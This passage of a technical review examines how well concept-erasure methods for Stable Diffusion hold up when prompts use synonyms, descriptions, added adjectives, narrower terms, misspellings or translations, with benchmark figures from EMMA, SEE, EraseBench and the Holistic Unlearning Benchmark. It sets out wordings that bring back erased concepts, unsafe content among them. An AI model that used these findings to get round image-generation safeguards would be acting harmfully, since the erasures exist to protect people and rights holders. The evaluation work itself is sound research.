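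The results for artists' styles are similar. When prompts name the artist, the retained share is 3% for ESD, 7% for UCE and 5% for MACE. With long descriptions, it rises to 41%, 55% and 63%. The description figures are less reliable for styles than for objects, because the original model reproduced the style in only 10.9% of images and readers misidentified a fifth of the descriptions they checked. A description of soft light and broken colour, for example, could fit several Impressionists besides Monet.

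Wei and colleagues call unsafe content the hardest domain, because the erasure scores are lowest there. The base rates are low too, and the correction makes the implicit prompts look considerably worse:

| Prompt | Original model: images flagged | Retained share, ESD | Retained share, UCE | Retained share, MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the category | 52.9% | 37% | 71% | 35% |
| Prefix | 45.4% | 35% | 91% | 54% |
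| Variant | 43.3% | 45% | 97% | 73% |
| Short description | 24.7% | 69% | 88% | 85% |
| Long description | 39.4% | 74% | 85% | 88% |

MACE's raw scores for the name and the short description are almost equal, at 81.4 and 79.1, but after correction, about a third of the unsafe images remain with the name and 85% with the description. UCE hardly works even with the name, so its small further decline is weak evidence about the effect of wording. ESD does best on the implicit prompts but also does the most damage to similar but harmless concepts, cutting their detection from 63.1% to 48.0%, while MACE cut it to 57.0%.

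False alarms are a bigger concern here than with objects. No method brought the flagged share below 15.9% for any kind of prompt, and some of those images may be harmless. If the detectors wrongly flagged 10% of all images, subtracting 10 points from both the edited and original rates would put MACE's retained share at 20% for names and 74% for short descriptions, so the gap between explicit and implicit prompts would remain. With only seven categories, one unusual category can also change an average noticeably.

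### Why high scores on celebrities prove little

Celebrities seem to be an exception. UCE scores 99.7 on their names and on both kinds of description, and MACE stays between 97 and 98. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the edits have removed the person however the prompt refers to them.

However, the unedited model scores 96.0 on short descriptions and 92.5 on long ones, because it draws the right person in only 4.0% and 7.5% of images, compared with 89.7% when the prompt contains the name. Wei and colleagues point out that the high scores arise by default. The descriptions are clear enough, since readers matched 93% of them to the right celebrity. But Stable Diffusion 1.4 rarely draws the right face from a summary of someone's career, so there is hardly anything for an edit to remove.

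Retained shares are of little help when base rates are this low. MACE's is 53% for short descriptions and 32% for long ones, but both figures depend on differences of a few percentage points. Concept ablation's result makes no sense as a retained share, because 9.3% of its images from short descriptions show the right person, more than twice the original model's rate. It also did better than the original at drawing celebrities it was supposed to keep (89.6% of images against 78.7%). One possible reason is that Wei and colleagues ran concept ablation with more denoising steps, using about twice the computation per image. A base rate is a fair comparison only if the original model runs with the same settings as the edited one.

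Some descriptions also reveal too much. Both descriptions of the comedian Aziz Ansari begin with the name of a television character he played, and the long one also uses his first name. A prompt like that is closer to explicit than implicit.

A newer generator that could identify people from descriptions would produce the right person more often before any edit, which would make the same test much more informative. EMMA's celebrity results can't show whether an edit to such a model would still work against descriptions.

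### Earlier tests with synonyms and paraphrases

Researchers tested other wordings on a smaller scale well before EMMA. The two main examples from before 2025 appeared in the papers that introduced the erasure methods MACE and Receler, and these tests are now mostly of historical interest.

In the MACE paper, Lu and colleagues (2024) erased ten everyday classes one at a time and tried three synonyms for each. With MACE, CLIP recognised the erased class in 8.5% of images prompted by name and 10.5% of those prompted by synonym. As shares of the base rates, these are 9% and 13%, a small leak. The corresponding shares for UCE were 14% and 28%. Results varied widely between classes. With UCE, CLIP recognised cars in 4.7% of images prompted by name and 37.3% of those prompted by synonym, which is 49% of the base rate for car synonyms. For cats, the share retained was under 3% with either kind of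 prompt.

*Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) uses the same test, with "jet", "aircraft" and "plane" for airplanes, and finds that ESD and MACE perform poorly on synonyms. Its figures for MACE are identical to those of Lu and colleagues, so they are not an independent replication.

To test Receler, Huang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write 50 paraphrases for each of ten classes. The paraphrases are captions of whole scenes and don't always mention the target directly. One for "airplane" describes a black stealth bomber flying low over a desert at dusk. The original model produced the target in 87.9% of images from the paraphrases. ESD's retained share rose from 18% with the class name to 45% with the paraphrases, UCE's from 18% to 48%, and Receler's from 16% to 20%.

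Cars were again difficult to erase. With paraphrases, UCE's retained share was 84% for cars, compared with 18% for cats. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that an edit for "car" doesn't treat a jeep as a car. This problem involves narrower terms as much as synonyms, and their paraphrases mix the two.

Bui and colleagues (2025) chose their synonyms more carefully. They collected candidates from ChatGPT, online thesauruses and image searches, then generated pictures of each with the original model. They kept a phrase only if the classifier's top five predictions included the right class for more than half of the phrase's pictures. They kept "trash truck" and "waste collection vehicle" as synonyms for "garbage truck", and "chapel" and "cathedral" for "church".

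Even after this selection, the classifier's top prediction was the target in only 58.5% of synonym images, compared with 78.0% of name images. The target was among its top five predictions in 92.5% of synonym images and 97.6% of name images. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from the classifier confusing similar classes rather than from the generator failing to draw the object, so the top-five measure is more useful here. For "cassette deck", the target class was never the top prediction but was among the top five 95% of the time.

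On that measure, when five classes were erased at once, MACE's retained share was 2% with names and 17% with synonyms. For concept ablation, the shares were 3% and 35%. Bui and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, redirects each target to a closely related concept. It was by far the best at keeping other objects intact, but it had the highest retained share with synonyms, at 41%, compared with 4% with names. UCE blocked nearly everything, with a retained share of 1% for synonyms, but it also damaged the classes it should have kept, even when prompts used their synonyms. For those prompts, the classifier's first guess was correct in 19.5% of images instead of 58.5%.

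*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench, a set of over 100 concepts with names, synonyms and short paraphrases. The paper compares ESD, UCE, MACE, Receler and AdvUnlearn. The last two methods train against prompts designed to bring the erased concept back. Gemini wrote the benchmark's prompts and CLIP classified the images. For ten objects, Receler's retained share was 9% with names and 22% with paraphrases, while AdvUnlearn's rose from 10% to 43%. Receler lost this advantage on artists, where its retained share rose from 12% with names to 56% with paraphrases.

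Amara and colleagues also found that protecting similar concepts can bring back the erased one. When they erased "cat" and set the method to preserve tigers, panthers and other similar animals, the model drew those animals better, but cats gradually reappeared as the list grew. Erasing a concept together with its paraphrases removed it more thoroughly than erasing the name alone, and left fewer distortions in pictures of related things.

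The next table compares the retained shares for objects. Each cell gives the share for the name, then the share for the other wording.

| Test | Other wording | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | scene captions | 18% → 45% | 18% → 48% | not tested |
| Lu and colleagues | three synonyms | 19% → 19% | 14% → 28% | 9% → 13% |
| Bui and colleagues | selected synonyms | 11% → 20% | 0% → 1% | 2% → 17% |
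| Amara and colleagues | short paraphrases | 28% → 56% | 48% → 76% | 18% → 42% |
| Wei and colleagues | variants | 11% → 30% | 18% → 34% | 1.5% → 16% |
| Wei and colleagues | long descriptions | 11% → 50% | 18% → 34% | 1.5% → 38% |

The share of pictures that still show an erased concept differs greatly between tests. With UCE, it is 1% for synonyms in one test and 76% for paraphrases in another. The tests use different concepts, settings and classifiers, and Bui and colleagues erased five classes at once, which made UCE's edit far more destructive. Concept ablation worked well on names in their experiment but hardly erased any objects in EMMA. Each share describes one implementation on one set of prompts, so none of them is a method's general leak rate.

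In every test, models retain at least as much of the erased concept when prompted with a synonym or description as when prompted with its name, and usually far more. The only tie is in Lu and colleagues' test. The ESD figures from that test are for ESD-u. Xue and colleagues also include equivalent expressions in their evaluation of CRCE.

### Are machine-written prompts a fair test?

Much of this evidence comes from prompts written by language models, which may not resemble what people type. Few people who want a picture of an apple would type a dictionary definition of one, so EMMA's descriptions are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would come across an erased concept. A retained share of 38% means that these prompts still produce 38% of the pictures they produced before erasure, not that 38% of users' requests would produce the erased concept.

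The prompts' stilted style matters less when testing whether an edit removed a meaning or only a word. For that test, the prompts need to be readable and to call for the target. The object prompts meet both requirements. Readers identified the object in every prompt they checked, and the original model drew the right object in over 70% of images. The leak also doesn't depend on the dictionary style, since ESD's retained share is 45% on Huang and colleagues' scene captions, which are closer to what people actually type, and about the same on EMMA's short descriptions.

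However, the human check covered only ten of the 79 objects and none of the variants, and picking the right answer from five options is easier than naming the object without them.

There is more reason to doubt the variants than the descriptions. ChatGPT had to supply ten for every object, including "fork", "zebra" and "stop sign", and few English nouns have ten synonyms. Bui and colleagues looked hard for synonyms for "golf ball" and found only minor variations. The original model does worse on variants than on any other kind of object prompt, probably because some are only loose synonyms. Even Bui and colleagues' carefully selected list for "English springer" includes "Welsh springer spaniel", a different breed. An edit that leaves Welsh springers alone has arguably worked correctly, but in this test any Welsh springer that the classifier mistakes for an English one counts as a leak.

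A description can also fit other things, as EMMA's short description of an apple fits a pear equally well. This ambiguity lowers the base rate, which the retained share takes into account, but it may also make the edits look more effective than they are. If an edit makes the model less likely to draw an apple, the model can draw a pear and still satisfy the prompt, and that picture counts as a successful erasure. A description that fits only apples would leave no such alternative, so the retained share for unambiguous descriptions could well be higher than EMMA's averages.

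## Narrower terms and added adjectives

After a developer erases "bird", a user can add an adjective to the erased word ("red bird") or name one kind of bird ("owl"). Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested both with a benchmark called SEE (Side Effect Evaluation).

SEE uses the same 79 COCO objects as EMMA and sorts them into 11 superclasses, or broader groups, such as "vehicle", "animal" and "food". Each prompt asks for an image of an object with up to three adjectives: a size (small, medium or large), a colour (red, green or blue) and a material (wooden, rubber or metallic). Each adjective can be left out, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. Every model generates four images per prompt.

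The benchmark compares six erasure methods: ESD, UCE, MACE, AdvUnlearn, RECE and SPM. RECE repeats UCE's kind of edit on embeddings that bring the concept back, and SPM adds a small adapter to the model for each concept. To evaluate the images, the benchmark classifies them with CLIP and asks three question-answering models (Qwen2.5-VL, BLIP and Florence-2) questions such as "Is there a car in the image?"

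### How much an adjective brings back

The original model draws the object in about 92% of images, even from prompts as odd as "small green rubber cup". After erasure, it does so in 23% to 35%, depending on the method and the judge. The table gives CLIP's figures, and the retained shares are calculated from them.

| Model | Images showing the erased object | Retained share | Images showing other objects | Retained share |
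|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7% | – | 92.2% | – |
| RECE | 23.1% | 25% | 57.6% | 63% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 27% | 54.9% | 60% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 31% | 55.5% | 60% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 32% | 66.9% | 73% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 35% | 53.9% | 58% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 37% | 53.3% | 58% |

The four judges' results differ by at most about three points, and four of the methods gave similar results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, so the leak doesn't depend on one judge or one version of the model.

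The bare name is only one of the 64 prompts in these averages. Saha and colleagues report its result separately for one object, "cup". After four of the methods erased "cup", CLIP found a cup in 8% to 10% of the images generated from that name alone, down from 92%. Their plots also show the erased object appearing more often when the prompt has more adjectives and when its CLIP embedding is farther from the target's, as the local-edit model predicts.

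The right-hand columns show that the edits also removed 27% to 42% of the pictures of objects that the developer wanted to keep. In EMMA, MACE removed 16% of the pictures of similar objects, so the edits in SEE were unusually destructive. Some of the fall in the target's rate in the left-hand columns may therefore come from general damage, and a less destructive edit might leave that rate higher.

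Results also vary widely between objects, which the averages don't show. Saha and colleagues list fork, bed and toaster as the easiest objects to erase, and car, couch and teddy bear as the hardest. After erasure with SPM, forks still appear in 21.4% of images and teddy bears in 85.9%. But the original model drew a fork in only 37.3% of images, so SPM's retained share for forks is 57%, well above its average of 37%. Forks look easy to erase mainly because the original model draws them badly. Teddy bears are hard for SPM to erase even by retained share, which is 88%.

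### Why "red bird" can work when "bird" fails

In one of SEE's examples, UCE, RECE, MACE and SPM stop the model from drawing a bird when the prompt is "an image of a bird", but all four edited models draw one when the prompt is "an image of a red bird". Both prompts contain the erased word, so a filter on the word "bird" would have blocked both.

The effect of an edit to the U-Net, however, depends on vectors rather than words. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so "bird" gets a different vector after "red" than it gets alone, and an edit like UCE's then applies only part of its correction. The end marker's vector, which was enough to produce a puppy in the MACE experiment, also changes.

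SEE doesn't test this explanation directly, but a later experiment supports it. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, argue that a single keyword is a "narrow point estimate" of a concept, and they changed the text on which existing methods train. To erase ten celebrities with ESD, they used 20 prompts per person that put the name in a context, such as "a photo of Henry Cavill waving". They tested prompts at eight levels of complexity and had a vision-language model score how closely each image resembled the person. The average score for the erased celebrities was 5.5 out of 100, compared with 11.8 for ordinary ESD, while the score for celebrities they wanted to keep rose from 31.7 to 46.2. Both versions trained with the same loss, so the extra contexts must have made the difference.

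Pham and colleagues also found that contextual prompts can do harm in methods that, like UCE, edit the response to embeddings. The encoder blends the name with its context, so suppressing the embedding of the whole prompt also suppresses "waving" or "smiling". Similarly, in SEE, all the methods shown can no longer draw a blue chair after the developer erases "blue couch".

In EMMA, however, joining a word to the name, as in "cutecat", brought back almost nothing beyond what the bare name did. Those prompts add one word rather than up to three, and they omit the space, which changes how the software splits the text into tokens. Neither benchmark isolates the cause, so it is less certain how large the adjective effect is than that it exists.

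### After erasing "vehicle", the model still draws cars

Saha and colleagues tested narrower terms by erasing the name of each superclass, such as "vehicle", and then prompting for its members, with and without adjectives. This time CLIP judged whether the picture showed the superclass. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result among the six methods.

| Erased superclass | Some of its members | Original model | Edited models | Retained share |
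|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor | traffic light, bench | 91.0% | 88.9–93.3% | 98–102% |
| Animal | dog, giraffe | 92.6% | 89.7–94.8% | 97–102% |
| Vehicle | car, bicycle | 95.7% | 91.6–95.4% | 96–100% |
| Appliance | oven, toaster | 91.0% | 87.8–91.0% | 96–100% |
| Food | pizza, apple | 94.3% | 87.9–93.8% | 93–99% |
| Furniture | chair, potted plant | 97.0% | 89.4–97.0% | 92–100% |
| Sports | kite, surfboard | 88.3% | 81.0–84.8% | 92–96% |
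| Electronic | laptop, cell phone | 86.0% | 78.6–81.2% | 91–94% |
| Accessory | umbrella, tie | 91.7% | 75.4–81.6% | 82–89% |
| Indoor | book, teddy bear | 86.0% | 57.4–62.2% | 67–72% |
| Kitchen | fork, cup | 94.5% | 58.9–66.1% | 62–70% |

Saha and colleagues report in their introduction that members evade the erasure more than 80% of the time in six superclasses, but in their results section they put the number at eight. In their table, the rates for all six methods are above 80% in seven superclasses (vehicle, outdoor, animal, sports, food, furniture and appliance), ranging from 81% to 97%. For accessory and electronic, some methods are above 80% and others below.

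The original model drew recognisable electronics in only 86% of images, so edited models that score around 80% have lost very little. Relative to the original model, eight superclasses kept more than 90% of their recognisable images under every method. Erasing the broader word had almost no effect on most members of these groups.

Narrower terms leak far more of the erased concept than added adjectives do. A local edit should produce this difference, since "an image of a car" doesn't contain the word "vehicle". Changing the replacement text is unlikely to help much. Bui and colleagues mapped erased classes to seven different replacements, including a synonym, a broader category and an empty prompt, and the damage stayed local with all of them.

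Saha and colleagues show sample images in which the models fail to draw food from "food" but draw a pizza from "a large pizza". The samples suggest that the edits worked on the erased names themselves, but they don't establish how often.

### Does "vehicle" mean every car?

Whether a car counts as a leak depends on what the developer meant by "vehicle". SEE assumes that a request to erase a concept covers everything below it in the hierarchy. That assumption suits a developer who erases "insect" because some users have a phobia, and who presumably wants beetles gone too. It suits several of SEE's own groups much less well. "Outdoor" is a label that the makers of COCO used to sort traffic lights, fire hydrants and benches, and a developer who erases "outdoor" is unlikely to expect to lose parking meters. The "furniture" group includes potted plants, and the "kitchen" group includes forks,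 which are kept in a kitchen but are not a type of kitchen.

Other researchers draw the line in different places:

- *UnHype*, an erasure method from 2026, includes narrower terms in the request. *UnHype* (2026) lists "an owl", "a warbler" and "a songbird" alongside "a bird" as texts to erase, and "a ferry" alongside "a ship".
- Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, start from the narrower terms. They erase particular birds, such as the macaw and the bald eagle, and take care to keep "bird" itself working.
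- Amara and colleagues count a beagle as something that should disappear with "dog", but a sundae as something that should survive the erasure of "ice cream".

None of these choices is wrong, but they give the same edited model different scores. If a developer erases "ice cream" and the model still draws sundaes, EraseBench counts that as a success, while SEE's rule would count it as a failure if sundaes are classed as a kind of ice cream.

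The problem remains in the groups where membership is clearest. A car is a vehicle, a dog is an animal, a pizza is food and an oven is an appliance, and the retained share in these four groups is at least 93%. This figure can't show whether the erasure worked, because that depends on what the developer meant to erase. Erasing the word "vehicle" falls far short if the aim was to remove every vehicle, but a high retained share is the correct result if the aim was to remove only the generic request.

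Narrower terms leak less when the erased word is an everyday one. Most of the object terms that Amara and colleagues call paraphrases are breeds or species, such as "poodle" for dog and "grizzly" for bear. No method's retained share exceeded 76% on these terms, and MACE's was 42%, compared with at least 90% in eight of SEE's superclasses. The two tests use different settings, but the gap is large.

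Adjectives don't raise the same doubt, because a red bird is still a bird. Material is a partial exception, since a "wooden bird" is probably a carving and a "rubber banana" is probably a toy. Of the 64 prompts for each object, 48 include a material, so SEE's averages depend heavily on these unusual requests. A developer who erases birds would probably want carved ones gone too, but results for size and colour alone would be clearer evidence.

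### Where the adjective and the attention go

Erasing an object can also cause the model to apply its adjective to another object in the prompt. Saha and colleagues wrote prompts with two objects, such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird", erased the first object and checked whether the second had taken on its adjective. When they erased "bench", for example, the models drew wooden birds. As measured by CLIP, the original model made this mistake in 35% of images, while the edited models made it in 52% (UCE) to 61% (SPM).

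Saha and colleagues report that size adjectives leak most, at rates of 67% to 76% in the four methods they break down, but the original model already misplaced sizes in 55% of images. The leakage rate for colour adjectives rose much more, from 20% to between 46% and 50%. The edits evidently weaken the noun but leave much of the adjective's effect intact, and the adjective then attaches to other things in the picture.

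They also examined cross-attention maps for single words. In an unedited model, attention to "horse" concentrates where the horse is and spreads out when the model fails to draw one. After erasure, the pattern reversed. Attention to the word stayed concentrated when the horse was gone, and it scattered over the background when the horse appeared despite the edit. Methods with more scattered attention also failed more often.

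One possible explanation is that the horse reaches the picture by another route, such as the vectors of other tokens or the self-attention layers. An edit could then disrupt attention to "horse" without removing the horse. Saha and colleagues did not test this. Their correlation is also based on only UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM and the original model, and the original model does not fit it, since its attention is concentrated and its picture contains a horse.

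### Erasing the variants one by one

If "red couch" gets past an edit for "couch", a developer could erase "red couch" as well. Saha and colleagues tried this with all the variants of an object, both in one joint edit and one after another. After a joint edit covering all 63 variants, the models still drew couches and teddy bears. Erasing the variants in sequence worked much better. In the examples shown, no method drew a teddy bear afterwards, although RECE and MACE still drew something like a couch.

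This comparison tracks only the erased object, but erasing concepts in sequence may also damage unrelated ones. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased 12 styles or 12 objects with concept ablation and a newer method. When they erased the targets one at a time, the targets stayed erased, but the models were losing unrelated concepts within a few requests. Erasing all the targets together from the original weights preserved far more of the unrelated concepts.

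Lee and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved from their original values. The distance grew sharply with each edit when they erased variants in sequence, but stayed nearly constant when they erased everything jointly. Sequential erasure may therefore work better in SEE simply because it changes the model more.

Longer sequences of edits can destroy the model's usefulness. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* reports the results of erasing 100 celebrities one after another. With both UCE and RECE, the classifier recognised none of the erased people, but also none of the 100 people the edits should have kept, down from 70.6%. With ESD, it recognised the erased celebrities in 23.0% of images and the kept ones in only 12.9%. With the paper's own method, which limits interference between edits, it recognised the erased celebrities in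 3.5% of images and the kept ones in 65.9%.

Those sequences removed many different concepts, while SEE's removed variants of a single object, so its damage may be smaller or more concentrated. Saha and colleagues would have had to report how well the model still drew chairs, beds and dogs to show whether the sequence erased couches or just broke the model.

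## Misspellings and translations

Unlike adding an adjective to "bird", misspelling or translating it changes the erased word itself, so the edited model receives a string it was not trained on. Whether the model generates birds again depends first on whether the text encoder still places that string near "bird".

### How a misspelled word reaches the U-Net

CLIP's tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000 pieces. OpenAI built it from mostly English text using byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair. A common word such as "dog" therefore has its own token. "Daog" is too rare to have one, so the tokenizer builds it from shorter pieces, perhaps "da" and "og", which are unrelated to dogs.

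The U-Net receives the text encoder's vectors, which can still represent a dog when the word is misspelled. A typing error therefore doesn't always defeat an edit, as it almost always would if the edit worked on tokens. The web captions in CLIP's training data contain many typing errors, and a caption about an "elephent" still came with a photograph of an elephant, so training moved the vectors for the two spellings closer together. For rarer errors, the rest of the prompt can help, since few words other than "dog" would fit in "a white daog plays with a red ball".

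A misspelling gets around an erasure only if the original model still draws the dog and the edit misses it, and these two conditions work against each other. UCE's formula shows how. Write the vector for the misspelled word as a multiple of the vector for "dog" plus a remainder u at right angles to it:

$$c=a\,c_{\text{target}}+u$$

If r is small, the edited matrix then gives

$$Wc\approx a\,v^*+W_{\text{old}}\,u$$

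The original matrix would have given a times the output for "dog", plus the same last term. So the edit replaces everything that the misspelling shares with "dog", whether a is 0.9 or 0.3, and leaves the remainder unchanged. Dogs come back only if the remainder contains enough information to draw one. It might, since information about a concept is spread across the embedding, and "daog" has at least two vectors where "dog" had one. The algebra doesn't show how often this happens, and ESD has no such formula.

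EMMA's prefix prompts, such as "cutecat", recovered little, but they are weak evidence about misspellings, which break up the name itself. CLIP's tokenizer marks the last piece of each word as an ending, so "cutecat" may well end in the same token as "cat".

### How often typing errors matter before any erasure

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, measured how often random typing errors change what a generator draws. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and SDXL-Turbo without erasing any concepts, so their results are closer to a base rate for misspelled prompts than to a measure of under-erasure.

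One experiment changed 10% of the words in captions from COCO, about one word in a typical caption. The software picked one of five errors at random: inserting, replacing, swapping or deleting a letter, or hitting a neighbouring key. It then generated images from both versions and used CLIP to score how well each image matched the correctly spelled caption. A statistical test checked whether the misspelled version scored lower. To save computation, the test ran in up to five rounds and stopped once the result was clear enough.

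For one example caption and Stable Diffusion 1.5, 347 of 400 misspelled versions showed no significant drop, but that caption was more robust than most. Across 36 captions, the test stopped early with a result of "no drop" for an average of 266 versions per caption and "drop" for 103, so more than a quarter of the early results were drops. These numbers varied a lot between captions. Changing 20% of the words made the example caption less reliable.

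Most single typing errors, then, leave the picture roughly as it was. Three features of the test make this less informative about erasure than it sounds:

- The error can fall on any word. A caption with "garss" in it says nothing about whether "daog" still produces a dog.
- Zhang and colleagues counted a misspelling only if CLIP's text encoder placed the changed caption close to the original. They needed some such rule, because one letter can turn "ball" into "bell", but it also throws out errors that the encoder handles badly. The errors that remain are the ones an edit is most likely to cover too.
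- "No significant drop" doesn't mean no drop. The test had a 70% chance of noticing a fall of half a standard deviation, so it would miss many smaller ones.

Autocorrect, Pyspellchecker and Gramformer each made the example caption more reliable when used to correct the prompt before it reached the generator. Autocorrect did best over the 36 captions.

On an erased model, the same tools should have the opposite effect on the picture. Turning "daog" back into "dog" restores the word on which the developer trained the edit, so the erasure applies as intended. This repair is easy to add, but users can remove it as easily as any other filter outside the model. It may also miss errors that produce real words. For example, *ProTIP* includes "a rad ball", and a tool that only looks words up in a dictionary would not change "rad".

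### How an English encoder picks up other languages

An English tokenizer treats the Spanish word "elefante" much like a misspelling of "elephant". "Perro", the Spanish for "dog", looks nothing like the English word, so the encoder can connect the two only if "perro" appeared in its training captions.

CLIP probably learned some translations from its training captions. OpenAI collected these captions with search terms taken mostly from English Wikipedia, but pages found that way still contain some text in other languages. Training pulls each caption towards its picture. If some photographs of dogs come with "dog" and others with "perro", both words move towards pictures of dogs and so towards each other, without anyone supplying a translation. Moon and colleagues note that large generators often learn such links without explicit multilingual training.

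The encoder also receives no label for the language of a prompt. The word "cane" means "dog" in Italian and "walking stick" in English, and only the surrounding words can suggest which meaning the user wants.

Coverage is probably much poorer for non-Latin scripts. The tokenizer works on bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and most Chinese characters three. The tokenizer's rules for merging bytes come from mostly English text, so few of them join the bytes of non-Latin scripts into whole words. A long Russian prompt can therefore split into more than the 77 tokens the encoder accepts, and the software cuts off the rest.

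Even among European languages that use the Latin alphabet, the original model's performance varies. These are base rates for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Moon and colleagues' tests:

| Language of the prompt | Celebrities | Artists' styles | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.8% | 63.8% | 68.3% |
| Spanish | 66.1% | 46.0% | 55.8% |
| French | 63.1% | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| German | 73.1% | 40.8% | 49.1% |
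| Italian | 69.1% | 43.6% | 44.5% |
| Portuguese | 71.7% | 41.6% | 53.6% |

When prompts are translated, styles and characters come out worse in every language, but celebrities come out better. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that the model follows less of the scene described in a foreign prompt and fills the picture with the person, the one thing it recognises, making the face easier to detect.

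### The translation test in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

These figures come from the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, which Moon and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025. It covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). They left out everyday objects, reasoning that nobody would realistically want to erase something as general as a car.

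The language model Llama 3.1 wrote the prompts in two steps. It first listed 15 attributes for a concept, such as attire or surroundings, and then wrote scenes that combined up to three of them. One prompt puts Pikachu in a knight's armour with a sword. Each concept has 10,000 English prompts. For the translation test, Moon and colleagues picked 1,000 of these at random and had a language model translate them into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. (The remaining 1,000 of the benchmark's 16,000 prompts per concept are optimised strings of the kind that no user would type.)

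The tests covered the six erasure methods described at the start (SLD, CA, ESD, UCE, MACE and Receler) and a seventh, Selective Amnesia. Selective Amnesia trains the model to draw something else in place of the target while penalising changes to the weights that matter most for other concepts. It took about 476 GPU-hours per concept, while none of the others took more than three.

As usual, a lower detection rate means better erasure, although the captions above the results for translated prompts state the reverse.

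For most of the edits, translating the prompt recovers less of the erased concept than leaving it in English. Averaged over the four categories, ESD's rate falls from 14.3% in English to 6.9% in translation. Part of that fall is unrelated to the erasure, because the original model's rate also falls, from 64.9% to 48.9%. But ESD's retained share, which is its rate divided by the original model's, still falls from 22% to 14%. UCE's retained share falls from 39% to 24% and Receler's from 13% to 6%. Only MACE's rises, from 23% to 25%.

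The averages hide large differences between categories. Each cell in the next table gives the retained share for English prompts, then for translated ones, calculated from the benchmark's rates.

| Method | Celebrities | Artists' styles | Characters | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 2% → 1% | 33% → 24% | 51% → 43% | 52% → 21% |
| CA | 4% → 19% | 65% → 54% | 48% → 50% | 68% → 59% |
| ESD | 14% → 10% | 15% → 7% | 7% → 3% | 53% → 51% |
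| UCE | 0% → 0% | 57% → 46% | 5% → 3% | 93% → 82% |
| Selective Amnesia | 0% → 0% | 31% → 24% | 24% → 18% | 51% → 42% |
| Receler | 1% → 1% | 6% → 3% | 4% → 2% | 42% → 31% |
| MACE | 0% → 0% | 31% → 17% | 7% → 6% | 53% → 94% |

Two columns of the table needed corrections. In French, German and Italian, the published character results for SLD and MACE are identical to their style results. This must be a copying error, so the table's character figures for these two methods use only Spanish and Portuguese. The benchmark's summary and its breakdown by category also give different averages for translated unsafe prompts, and the table uses the breakdown. With both corrections, MACE's overall retained share is about 23% in translation, the same as in English.

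Results differ little among these five languages. For example, UCE's retained share for styles is between 44% and 47% in each.

Translated prompts may recover less because the model understands their clues less well. The English prompts contain many clues besides the name. One for Mario mentions a red mushroom and a question-mark block, and EMMA showed that descriptions like these can bring back a concept on their own. In Spanish, such clues would help less, while the name is still there for the edit to suppress. This would also explain why the retained share falls most consistently for styles, where the original model does much worse in translation. This is a guess, because the benchmark doesn't separate the name from the rest of the prompt.

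### Two cases where translation does bring the concept back

The retained share rises by more than two percentage points in only two of 28 comparisons. One is concept ablation on celebrities, where the share of images showing the erased person rises from 2.2% to 12.8%.

Most of the increase with translated prompts comes from two of the ten people. After an edit to erase Taylor Swift, the model draws her in 2.1% of images from English prompts and 44.4% from translated ones. For Tom Cruise, the figures are 0.5% and 37.5%. The translated rates are 57% and 62% of the original model's rates on translated prompts. The effect appears in all five languages, so one bad batch of translations can't be the cause. For the other eight people, the average rate rises only from about 2.5% to 5.7%.

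Swift's and Cruise's names are spelled the same way in every language of the test, so the edit's effect must depend partly on the English words around the name. Similarly, some edits for "bird" stopped working when the prompt contained "red bird". It is unclear why this happened with Swift and Cruise but not with Brad Pitt. Moon and colleagues used more training steps and a higher learning rate for celebrities, so another run of concept ablation might behave differently.

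The second case is MACE on unsafe content. The edit is close to useless against translated prompts, though it probably doesn't increase the total share of unsafe images. By category, the original model produces unsafe images from 30.1% of translated prompts for nudity, 39.1% for disturbing images and 43.9% for violent ones, an average of 37.7%. MACE's rates are 31.0%, 37.2% and 37.9%, an average of 35.4%. The benchmark's summary also gives 35.4% for MACE, but it gives 32.2% for the original model, which doesn't match the category rates.

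Even so, MACE's retained share for disturbing images rises from 34% in English to 95% in translation. This may be because Moon and colleagues trained this edit on two lists of English words, and a translated prompt contains few of them. But UCE and concept ablation also start from English text, and their retained shares fall in translation.

MACE's edit for unsafe content also badly damaged the model's response to ordinary English captions. On ImageReward, a score that predicts how well people would like an image for a given prompt, the model dropped from 0.17 to −1.40, far below any other method. Some of the apparent erasure in English may be this damage, and foreign words may avoid both the damage and the erasure. If so, the English result overstates how well MACE erased unsafe content.

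SLD shows the opposite trend, falling from 52% to 21%. It doesn't edit the model's weights, so there is no edit for a foreign word to bypass. It uses the same English description of unwanted content whatever the language of the prompt, and a prompt that the model only partly understands presumably counteracts that description less.

### The names mostly stay the same

The test involves less translation than it appears to, because "Taylor Swift" and "Pikachu" are the same in English and Portuguese, as are most artists' names. Apart from those for unsafe content, nearly all the translated prompts are still explicit prompts, with the target's usual name in a foreign sentence. The test therefore shows that an edit for a name generally still works when the surrounding words change language. It doesn't show whether an edit for "dog" also works for "perro" or "Hund", because the benchmark doesn't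 include everyday objects.

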